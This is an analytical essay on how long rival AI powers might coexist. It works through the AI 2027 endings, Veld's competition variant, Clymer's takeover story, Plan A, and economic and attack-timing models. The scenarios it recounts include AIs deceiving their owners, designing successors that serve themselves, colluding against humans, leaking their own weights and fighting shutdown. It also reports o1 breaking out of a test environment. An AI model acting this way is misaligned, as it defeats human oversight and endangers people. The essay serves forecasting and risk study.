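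Drexler revisited his model in 2023, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He kept the main idea, that general intelligence can be a property of a flexible system of services, including services that do AI research, and applied it to large language models and foundation models generally. He also said, in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, that he didn't mean to disregard concerns about agents, and that their importance was "assumed, not debated".

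### The agents of 2025 and 2026

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that laboratories are trying to make AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. They also argue that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, even if its makers want a docile tool. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

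Their point about demand counts against Drexler's expectation that agents would offer little extra value, if "agent" means a system that plans and acts for a long time without supervision. Laboratories deployed such systems in 2025 and 2026. But many of these systems consist of several parts, with one handing out subtasks and others doing or checking the work, which is close to Drexler's picture of complex services that call on simpler ones. An agent that spends a day writing a program and then stops is still doing a bounded job for a client. So the spread of agents does not show that the services period has ended, though it makes the boundary harder to see.

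The o1 case is more troubling for Drexler because the task was narrow. He expected strong training to remove behaviour that a task doesn't need. But repairing the test environment helped with the task, so training for success would tend to encourage it. A capable system with a bounded goal can still go outside the limits its owner intended, and the owner may not want to punish a shortcut that works.

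Longer jobs would further weaken the distinction between services and agents. Running a company at a profit, unlike translating a book, has no natural end, even if the owner renews the instruction every year. An agent with that job has good reason to protect its budget, improve its methods and keep customers away from rivals. If owners extend their agents' jobs from a day to a month and then to a year, the economy of services could turn into an economy of agents without anyone deciding to replace it. Each company and state might still have its own agents and be no closer to defeating the others.

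## How long do rival AIs last in the dated scenarios of 2025 and 2026?

Since 2025, several forecasters have written stories in which companies and states set powerful AI agents against one another, with dates for most of the steps. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, to superintelligence, and then splits into two endings. In one, AI kills almost everyone, and in the other, the United States comes to dominate a world government. In both, the leading American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor called Consensus-1, which replaces them.

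"AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, doesn't state how long the rivals coexist, but its dates imply a year and a half to three years, depending on the ending and on which event counts as the end. They aimed for predictive accuracy and call the scenario their best guess, though only one of many possible futures. When they published it in April 2025, they thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

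AI 2027 places the rivalry in the part of the scenario its writers trust least. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, and they warn that this period is much harder to predict. By October 2027, when the endings diverge, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player.

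### The theft of Agent-2

The American and Chinese systems first become strategically important in February 2027. A model called Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. Chinese spies and hackers take under two hours to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The US president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

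A reader could also count from August 2027, when both governments recognise the stakes. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres, and Beijing concludes that a small gap in AI now will become a critical military gap later. DeepCent is two months behind. China has 10 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, compared with 20 per cent for OpenBrain and 70 per cent for all American companies.

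### The race ending

In September 2027, OpenBrain researchers find signs that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. In October, after a whistleblower tells the press, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because a pause could let DeepCent take the lead. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. During 2028, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the American government, and the United States and China both build robot factories and new weapons.

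The two governments make their deal in 2029. They agree to stop the arms build-up and replace both AIs with Consensus-1, which they believe will look after both countries. In their notes to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that it really serves the two AIs that designed it. From then on it has no rival. The story gives no month for the deal, but places it before a passage about "late 2029", so it falls somewhere between January and about October:

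- February 2027 to January 2029 = 23 months
- February 2027 to October 2029 = 32 months

Starting in August 2027 reduces the range to between 17 and 26 months.

The narrator says that people probably had their last plausible chance of controlling their future in December 2027, long before the rivalry ends and only ten months after the theft. Most people die in mid-2030, at least eight months after the rivalry ends. Dating the end of the multipolar world by human extinction would therefore give a duration of about 40 months.

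The two AIs also stop being enemies before they merge. During 2028, the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, recognises that Agent-5 is deceiving its owners, and the two agree to support each other against humans while their governments keep arming against each other. As allies, the two systems could still come into conflict, but merging into Consensus-1 removes that possibility.

The last stage of the rivalry is much longer in subjective time than in calendar time. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that copies of Agent-5 think about 200 times as fast as a human on average, so each copy would experience the first half of 2028 as about 100 years. At the same speed, the 12 to 21 months from January 2028 to the deal would be 200 to 350 years.

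China's survival until 2029 needs explaining, because its lag in 2027 seems large enough to decide the contest. In September 2027, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and by November DeepCent is three months behind. At Agent-4's pace, those 13 weeks would be worth 13 years of ordinary research.

Two things slow the leader in the story. First, software research runs into diminishing returns. In an example from Kokotajlo and his colleagues, human researchers would reach the limits of a line of work after five to ten years, and AIs working 100 times as fast would reach them after about 18 to 37 days. A leader that has hit a limit stops pulling away, which gives a follower three months behind time to reach it too. Second, weapons and robots take time to build, however quickly an AI can design them.

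Kokotajlo and Lifland also write that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because if it started settling space a few years late, it would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach. If it made a risky attack while humans still had nuclear weapons, they might stop it permanently. This explains why it would wait and bargain. But with so little to lose by waiting, it might also wait ten years, and the story gives no strong reason for the deal to come in 2029 rather than later.

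### The slowdown ending

In the story's other path, two committee members vote the other way and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older, more transparent models. It loses its lead, and by December 2027 the two countries have AIs of similar ability. But the US government has taken over most of the computing power of OpenBrain's American competitors, so OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. It pulls ahead again and has a superintelligence, Safer-4, by April 2028.

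In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. It admits that it cares nothing for China and wants resources in space. Safer-4 is stronger and does serve its American owners, so it gets most of space and freedom to act on Earth, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The Chinese government believes it is signing an ordinary peace treaty.

- February 2027 to July 2028 = 17 months
- August 2027 to July 2028 = 11 months

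The agreement can't be enforced until Consensus-1 is running. The two countries begin replacing their chips in August 2028 and expect to need several months. In October, the new chips are still a minority. If the countries finish around the turn of the year, that will be nearly two years after the theft. Political unification comes around 2030, about three years after the theft, when AI-assisted protesters and plotters overthrow the Chinese government and countries join a federal world government under obvious American control.

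Kokotajlo and his colleagues first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending to describe what would most likely leave humans in control if the story branched at the same point. They don't recommend the slowdown ending. It also doesn't have equal standing as a forecast, so its shorter interval shouldn't be averaged with the race ending's longer one.

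### How Consensus-1 ends the rivalry

Consensus-1 makes the treaty hard to break because it replaces the AIs that might break it. Both sides install chips that can run only the new system, and each watches the other do so. If one side changed its mind after 30 per cent of its machines had switched over, it would have to fight those machines as well as all of its opponent's forces. A few hidden data centres wouldn't help it much once most of its own infrastructure was required to find and expose them.

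Consensus-1 is close to the enforcement agency in Bostrom's treaty, which would in effect be a singleton. In the race ending, it combines the aims of the two rival AIs. In the slowdown ending, it enforces a division between the American side and DeepCent-2, which keep separate shares of space. They still have different aims, but neither can use force against the other once most chips run Consensus-1.

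The arrangement depends on the AIs being able to build a more powerful system and know what it will do. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say this can't be done today, but expect it to be easy once someone has solved superintelligence alignment. If it stayed hard even for superintelligent designers, neither side could safely hand its weapons to a joint successor. The rivals would have to rely on inspections and threats instead, and the multipolar world might last much longer than it does in either ending.

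### Four contenders, then three AIs

In *AI 2027*, one American company, OpenBrain, is well ahead. At the start of 2026, several real companies were competing closely for the lead, and Steven Veld wrote *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) to see how the story would change if that continued. He gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind. He also assumes that OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, would fight to avoid being shut down. He keeps the original dates to isolate the effect of these two changes.

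Veld's race begins in January 2027 with four contenders, the three American companies and DeepCent. The three American projects become one in about ten months. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph in early October, and in early November the US president forces the sale of most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

Yet the number of countries with a powerful AI rises. In September, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its disloyalty, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. It forms an alliance with DeepCent's system, later renamed Deep-2, and then hides copies of itself in data centres around the world. On 5 November it publishes its own weights. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, begin to use it because they fear the United States will leave them behind. Counting companies in November would wrongly suggest that power was concentrating, because anyone with enough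 computers could run one of the world's strongest AIs.

On 4 December, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, and they expect to fall behind as the Americans use their larger supply of chips. They offer a deal to Elara-3, the Elaris system, which is loyal to the United States. Elara-3 would probably win a war but wants to avoid the deaths, so it accepts. America and its allies get 25 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent and Deep-2 gets 50 per cent. As in *AI 2027*, the three AIs design a Consensus-1 to enforce the bargain.

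- January 2027 (race begins) to December 2027 (AIs make their deal) = 11 months
- January 2027 to December 2028 (Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips) = 23 months

More than half of the 23 months is spent making and installing chips. The AIs agree within weeks, but have to wait about a year for factories to produce enough hardware. In the meantime, governments shut down roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips. Veld says the treaty could break down at any time during this stage. If it did, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would try to take over, and a world war would follow.

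He doesn't know whether a breakdown or a lasting deal is more likely, and he chose the lasting deal largely because it was easier to model. This weakens the story as evidence that such rivalries end in about two years. In the branch he left out, the war might end sooner with one winner, or leave several damaged powers still fighting.

Rivalry between AIs that act for themselves is even shorter in Veld's story. Agent-4 escapes in late October and makes its deal in December, at most about two months later. This is the period that matters to writers who count from when an AI is free of its makers, but by then the companies have been racing for more than nine months.

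One reader of the story doubted that ownership would mean much at this scale. They expected today's ways of acquiring computing power, and of helping or sabotaging competitors, to last only a few more doublings. Another reader replied that Consensus-1 would stop each AI from taking more than its share, using a robotic police force if necessary. In that interpretation, the world has one highest authority by the end of 2028, though three AIs with different aims still operate under it.

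Veld was surprised that his ending was so close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He wonders whether the similarity reflects "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or his own lack of imagination, since he took the idea from *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo also helped him choose the events. The two stories are therefore better treated as one group's view of how such a rivalry would end than as two independent estimates.

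Veld offers a reason for the similarity. Agent-4 and Deep-2 can trust each other for a while because neither could seize power alone. They can't trust Elara-3 in the same way, because it might soon become strong enough to dispose of them both. Inspections and idle data centres can keep the peace temporarily, but they are expensive, so all sides have reason to want a permanent enforcer. Veld compares this to people accepting a government because they want someone to stop their neighbours stealing from them.

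The argument is strongest when the balance of power is about to shift. If the three AIs had expected to stay equally strong, the weaker ones would have had less need to settle quickly, and the drawbacks of a permanent enforcer might have seemed too great.

### Two years and fifteen years

Two other stories give lengths of time in their titles, but neither is an estimate of how long rivalry lasts. Clymer (2025), in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, describes a company whose AI improves itself through a training loop until it produces a far more powerful system called U3. The company doubts U3's loyalty but ignores most of its doubts under pressure from commercial and foreign competitors. U3 hides its aims, becomes superintelligent and secretly gains control of the company's computers.

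The two years begin in early 2025, when AI models can operate a computer but are still far from superintelligence. They include the whole rise of U3 as well as any contest between advanced AIs. The scenario therefore implies that rivals last at most about two years, and less if counted from when several parties have human-level systems. Clymer presents the story as plausible, not as a measurement of how long rivals could last.

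In Clymer's story, competition helps end the rivalry because it gives the company a reason to keep using an AI it doesn't fully trust. The same happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the main argument against shutting down Agent-4 is that DeepCent is only two months behind. A close rival can therefore make it more likely that an AI will dominate the world, even if it prevents a human government from doing so.

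Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future* covers a much longer period, in three parts that run from 2025 to 2027, 2027 to 2030 and 2030 to 2040. It describes what might happen if current trends in AI continue, and Laine calls it "deliberately extremely specific". The fifteen years are the length of the whole story, so they can't be used as an estimate of how long rival AI powers would last before one of them won.

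### A decade under treaty

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which several AI powers coexist for far longer. The United States and China agree to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, and each verifies that the other complies. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's aim of having "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence". The companies would be open about almost everything except their model weights, so that outside groups could check what they were doing.

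Superintelligence arrives in 2040, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced a podcast episode about the plan. They describe the time before it as a cautious decade in which people work on alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Subtracting a decade from 2040 puts the start at about 2030:

2040 − 2030 = about 10 years

This is a minimum for the coexistence the plan calls for. Superintelligence arrives at the end of the decade, but that need not end the division between countries and companies. If they were still separate in 2040, their rivalry would already have lasted ten years and could continue. Critch's fast story gives only a minimum for the same reason.

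*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A as a proposal and the least bad plan Kokotajlo knows of. The ten years are how long he would like the transition to take if governments cooperated. They are not a forecast, and he does not claim that governments will cooperate.

Kokotajlo thinks world output might double every year even on the slow path under the plan. Over ten years, that would be the same ten doublings that Hanson allows for the age of em, but spread over a decade instead of ten months.

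The timing of the treaty explains much of the difference between Plan A and *AI 2027*. In Plan A, governments agree before superintelligence exists, while several companies can still inspect one another and change course. An agreement that early can keep the powers separate. In *AI 2027*, China asks for a pause in November 2027, but the Americans refuse because they think they are winning. When a treaty comes, superintelligent AIs design it and use it to replace both sides' systems, so an agreement this late may combine the powers.

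### The intervals side by side

| Story | Starting event | End event | Interval | Cause of the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | China steals Agent-2, February 2027 | Deal to install Consensus-1, 2029 | 23 to 32 months | Two disloyal AIs merge |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | China steals Agent-2, February 2027 | Humans lose their last chance of control, December 2027 | 10 months | Agent-5 wins the trust of the US government |
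| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | China steals Agent-2, February 2027 | AIs agree on Consensus-1, July 2028 | 17 months | The stronger AI buys off the weaker |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | China steals Agent-2, February 2027 | US-led world government, around 2030 | About 3 years | AI-assisted coup in China |
| Veld | Four-way race, January 2027 | Three AIs agree on Consensus-1, December 2027 | 11 months | Bargain under threat of war |
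| Veld | Four-way race, January 2027 | Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, end of 2028 | 23 months | New hardware enforces the bargain |
| Clymer | AI models can operate computers, early 2025 | U3 takes over | At most about 2 years | One AI secretly seizes control |
| *Plan A* | Slow development begins, about 2030 | Superintelligence arrives, 2040 | At least about 10 years | None by then, if the powers stay separate |

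### What if the dates slip?

AI has progressed more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later put nearer 75 per cent. The rivalry in the scenario doesn't begin until February 2027, so these figures are evidence about when rivals will appear and only indirect evidence about how long they will coexist.

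The theft of Agent-2 comes 22 months after publication. At the slower rates, the world would take longer to reach that point:

- 22 months ÷ 0.75 = about 29 months, which moves the start to September 2027
- 22 months ÷ 0.65 = about 34 months, which moves the start to February 2028

If everything afterwards took as long as in the race ending, the deal would come between August 2029 and October 2030. The rivalry would still last between 23 and 32 months, because its start and end would be delayed by the same amount.

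Veld similarly thinks much of his own story would unfold the same way in 2030 or 2035, because its course depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the date. His team still considered 2027 one of the likelier years for superhuman AI, though it was not their median date, and he still thought a fast takeoff was highly plausible.

Slow progress before the rivalry may still suggest slow progress during it. In a note on the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that if AI took longer to surpass the best human programmers, they would also expect a longer takeoff. The difficulty of each step is some evidence of how hard the next will be. If the 65 per cent rate applied to the whole rivalry, the scenario's "race" ending would take 35 to 49 months from theft to deal, or about three to four years.

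The range could be wider still. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought the progress they describe for 2027, from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses humans at everything, might plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. In the race ending, ten months pass between the theft and December 2027. That period would shrink to two months at five times the speed and stretch to 50 months at a fifth of it. If the later stages stayed the same length, the whole rivalry would last anywhere from 15 months to six years.

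The later stages could also change, though not necessarily in the same direction. From 2028, the story depends heavily on robot factories, weapons and the replacement of chips. If AI research reached superintelligence a few years later, the world might already have more robots and chip factories, and the powers could arm or install a joint successor faster. A political delay would have the opposite effect. Plan A puts superintelligence in 2040 because governments choose to hold it back, although Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 when he presented the plan.

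## How quickly could one AI power outgrow its rivals?

In most of the scenarios that give dates, the rivalry ends in a bargain or a secret takeover. A power could also win by growing faster than the others until they no longer mattered. How long that would take depends on the leader's starting share and how much faster it grows.

### Steady growth

Let *a* be the leader's growth rate, *b* the growth rate of everyone else, and *x* the leader's share of total output at the start. The leader's output divided by everyone else's is *x*/(1 − *x*), and this ratio grows at the rate *a* − *b*. The time the leader needs to reach a share *y* is therefore

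time = [ln(y/(1 − y)) − ln(x/(1 − x))] ÷ (a − b)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the rates are continuous, so a power that doubles its output every year has a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. To reach 99 per cent, it would have to raise the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's from 1:3 to 99:1, a 297-fold increase, or 8.2 doublings. If American output doubled every year and everyone else's every two years, the ratio would double every two years, and reaching 99 per cent would take about 16 years.

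| Leader's growth | Growth of the rest | From 25% to 50% | From 50% to 90% | From 25% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 2% a year | 113 years | 225 years | 584 years |
| Doubles every year | Doubles every two years | 3.2 years | 6.3 years | 16.4 years |
| Doubles every month | Doubles every two months | 3.2 months | 6.3 months | 1.4 years |
| Doubles every month | Doubles every year | 1.7 months | 3.5 months | 9 months |

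The formula holds only if the leader keeps growing faster than its rivals. A head start doesn't guarantee this, because the rivals may go through the same growth a little later.

### A head start of four months

If a follower repeats the leader's growth after a fixed lag, the leader's advantage in size is

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a lag of four months, this gives:

| Output doubles every | Leader's output ÷ follower's | Leader's share of the two together |
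|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.02 | 50.4% |
| Year | 1.26 | 56% |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 72% |
| Month | 16 | 94% |
| 2 weeks | about 415 | 99.8% |

As long as the two economies keep the same constant doubling time, the ratio of their sizes doesn't change. If both doubled every year, a leader four months ahead would still be only 1.26 times as large as its follower a century later. For a four-month lead to give the leader 99 per cent of their combined output, the two economies would have to double about every 18 days.

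If growth is superexponential, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the same lag contains more and more doublings and the ratio grows. Tom Davidson builds on this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He expects such growth after AGI because an economy could then turn its output directly into more labour, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

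Davidson considers two countries on the same accelerating growth path, one with an economy 50 per cent larger. At today's growth of about 3 per cent a year, the larger country is 14 years ahead. If both stay on the path until output doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

He illustrates the acceleration with the curve

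Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is a constant. On this curve, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. If the larger country starts at 3 per cent a year, the smaller one starts at 2 per cent. The larger country's advantage then takes about 17 years to rise from 1.5 to 2, and nearly 15 more to reach 10. It goes from 10 to 99 in only 20 months, and by then the leader's output doubles in about a month. Two powers could therefore look fairly evenly matched for decades before one rapidly left the other behind. Like Roodman's curve, this one soon sends output to infinity and can't be taken literally, but Davidson thinks physical infrastructure might eventually double in weeks.

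### Does the lag stay the same?

These calculations assume that the lag stays the same in calendar time while growth speeds up. Kokotajlo relied on a similar assumption in 2019, six years before *AI 2027*. He imagined a "soft takeoff" that resembled the Industrial Revolution but ran 10 to 100 times as fast. In the industrial era, he argued, a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough to conquer the world. For example, a single ship of a new type could have beaten a fleet of the type it replaced. At 10 times the speed, a three-year lead should be enough, and at 100 times, a lead of 0.3 years. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

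Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In his model, projects discover ideas and either publish them or keep them secret. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it progresses. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas but not in time. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate on to a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

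The leader's lead in time shrinks if most new ideas are public, for example if it finds 10 per cent of them itself and takes the rest from public research. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars that get most of their acceleration from a wind that pushes both equally. The leading car still gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds falls dramatically. He concludes that staying three years ahead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

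This correction could cancel the effect of faster growth. Suppose that output doubles every year, the follower is four months behind, and growth then speeds up tenfold. If the lag stays at four months, the leader's output rises from 1.26 times the follower's to about 10 times. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, to 12 days, the ratio stays at 1.26. Bostrom's example of a few days' lead raises the same problem, since leaks might speed up as much as research.

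Kokotajlo kept part of the conclusion. He thought a corporation that began a takeoff of several years with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research would probably still gain a decisive advantage, because it would find so much of the new knowledge itself that public research would do less to help its rivals catch up.

### Half the world economy

Davidson argues that the first obstacle to a country outgrowing its rivals is trade. A large economy grows faster because of its size, but countries that trade with each other can grow like a single larger economy. If the United States had 25 per cent of world output and cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75 per cent could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. On this argument, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

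Forethought suggests that AI might take one country past that point. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. An eightfold gain would raise the ratio of America's output to the rest of the world's from 1:3 to 8:3, giving it 73 per cent of the total. The same gain would give China two-thirds. Britain took four centuries, but a country that doubled its output every year would make the same relative gain in six years if the rest of the world took two years to double its output.

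A bloc of countries might not need the gain to produce most of the world's output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of it. Without Australia, which produces 1.5 per cent, the bloc's share would fall to about 49 per cent.

No country makes everything it needs, so leaving world trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week would recover in 11 days. He thinks a government might accept such a short setback in return for lasting dominance, or avoid most of it by withdrawing gradually. But these recovery times depend on growth continuing through the break. A country that could no longer make advanced chips might lose the source of its fast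 growth as well as two-thirds of its output.

### Copying at human speed and machine speed

Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection to the idea that one AI power could outgrow its rivals. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States during the twentieth century. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. Customers can train their own models on the answers they buy from the leader's, and engineers can take a robot apart to learn how it works.

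American companies would also have good reason to spread the technology. AI is most useful when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. Forethought describes American AI instructing German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to block copying. He can imagine a small group doing this after a coup, or the United States and its allies doing it to authoritarian countries.

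Kokotajlo disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if the leader advances 100 times as fast as today, people elsewhere will still take apart its products at human speed, and whatever they copy will be obsolete by the time they can make it. He added that theft would become harder because AIs would replace the people who know the secrets. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, which should speed up copying as much as invention.

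Kokotajlo was thinking of one country with superintelligence and others months behind, whereas Davidson had assumed that several countries would have powerful AI. Davidson then accepted that in a takeoff like that of *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more intelligently. Rivals with six-month-old AI could then be too slow at copying the leader.

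Kokotajlo reckons that a six-month lead at 100 times the normal pace would equal 50 years of ordinary military progress. He is again measuring the lead in calendar time, and he had said that such a lead would shrink if most ideas were public. That correction applies less to his 2025 version because the leader's discoveries would come from AIs inside its own data centres. But if the leader sold access to those AIs, or if two leading companies competed for foreign customers, followers could use nearly the same systems.

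### From a trillion dollars to four hundred trillion

Even a follower that can't copy fast enough may catch up once progress in software slows. The leader has to use its lead to build factories and robots before that happens. Forethought gives an example in which a single company starts with $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company's machines double in number every month, it finishes ahead:

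$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

If they double once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company needs almost nine years.

In the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter suggested starting the nine-month period later, when the AI is much better than the first AGI and can design faster machines. Another possibility was an initial doubling time of 2.4 months that halved after every three doublings. Davidson accepted that the company's chances were better than he had thought, but would still bet against it. He thought the most plausible case was a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital, and robots that at first double every month. If they kept doubling monthly, the company would have only $16 trillion after six months, 4 per cent of what the rest of the world has. To match the rest of the world in that time,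 it would need an average doubling time of about 17 days.

The leader might also need help from existing companies. ASML, a Dutch manufacturer, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and work with the follower. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence could buy the company, steal its data, or bribe its staff and suppliers. Davidson answered that ASML keeps secrets on offline machines and in people's heads, and that its factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output. Replacing ASML would take months, which might use up most of the lead.

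Kokotajlo gave a chance of between 5 and 50 per cent that superintelligences could go from better AI to something like self-copying nanobots in under three months. If they could, the existing stock of factories would hardly matter; otherwise, the time needed to build physical things would support Davidson's more cautious answer.

### An attack instead of a race

Rivals may act before the leader outgrows them. Davidson deliberately leaves military action out of his argument, and Kokotajlo's version assumes that nobody attacks or imposes a strong blockade. If the leader doubles its output every year and the rest double theirs every two years, the leader takes 6.3 years to go from half of world output to 90 per cent, and the others can act during that time. If everything happens twelve times as fast, they have 6.3 months.

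Size alone may not be enough for domination. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote to Davidson, in an exchange published under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, that the American economy is already 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's. Nuclear deterrence still prevents the United States from dominating either country. If two AI powers each doubled in size every month, a four-month lead would make one 16 times as large as the other, which is about America's current advantage over Russia.

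The leader could also attack early. In the model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first of two power-seeking AIs prepares an attack while the second prepares a defence. The attack succeeds, leaving one power, if

attack time < lag + defence time

Attack and defence times start at the end of each AI's takeoff. The length of takeoff cancels out because it is the same for both.

If the leading AI needs 100 days to prepare an attack, and the second AI needs 50 days to prepare a defence but starts 51 days later, the defence is ready on day 101, one day too late. If scarce resources make both preparations take 50 per cent longer, the attack comes on day 150 and the defence is ready on day 126, so both AIs survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also calculate the chance of a single power emerging when these times are uncertain. With an average lag of 60 and average attack and defence times of 6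 and 3, a single power is almost certain. With an average lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. In another example, where the lag is probably months and the other times are days, they put the chance at 92 per cent or more.

These inputs are illustrative, though the paper suggests that the attacker may well have the advantage. In cyber warfare, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, while the defender has to find nearly all of them. The advantage may move to the defender as both sides spend more. Having more AIs also makes a single winner less likely, because the attacker has to defeat all the others.

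The model stops after one round, but it limits how long the two AIs can coexist if the attack succeeds. After both have completed takeoff, they coexist for the attack time minus the lag, which must be less than the defence time. In the example, that is 49 days. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the attack comes before the second AI completes its takeoff.

The limit holds only if the leader attacks at once and no bargain is possible, as the basic model assumes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider AIs that weigh pros and cons. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack. A leader that spent a year checking whether its attack would work could therefore extend the rivalry by a year, or give the follower time to make itself safe.

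### Many into one, but never one into many

Another argument for consolidation doesn't depend on growth or attack times. One power can replace several, and if it can prevent every challenge to its rule, the world will never have several powers again. In probability theory, a condition like this, which a system can enter but not leave, is called an absorbing state. If the chance of entering it in each period never falls below some fixed level above zero, the world will almost certainly enter it eventually.

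Eventual consolidation could come next year or centuries from now. If the chance of consolidation is 10 per cent each time the world economy doubles, the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 doublings. That is ten months at Hanson's rate of one doubling a month, or 150 years at today's rate of one every 15 years. The chance that the powers remain divided for longer than ten doublings is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the risk of consolidation comes from something tied to the calendar, such as elections or the ageing of human rulers, faster economic growth might not shorten the wait.

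Consolidation is also not inevitable if the chance of it falls quickly enough with each doubling. If the chance is 10 per cent in the first doubling, 5 per cent in the second, 2.5 per cent in the third, and keeps halving, there is about an 81 per cent chance that consolidation never happens. Rivals that perfected their defences or spread out into space might face a falling risk like this.

A dominant power is not necessarily a singleton, since even a country with 90 per cent of world output might break up. Forethought considers a group of 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the winners together, or a government could stop part of its country from leaving. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* doubted that a government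 could prevent this if a rich elite owned nearly all the AI, because the government's power would no longer rest on the population.

If a dominant power had a 5 per cent chance of splitting in each doubling, and divided powers had a 10 per cent chance of uniting, the world would be divided about a third of the time in the long run. The date of the first consolidation would then not be the date when multipolarity ended for good.

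An economic lead may also be temporary because the leader's growth slows when it reaches the limits of technology, and the others can then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by taking the solar system's resources first, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A power with 90 per cent of world output that claimed 90 per cent of those resources would keep its share even after everyone had the same technology.

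### The leads of 2026

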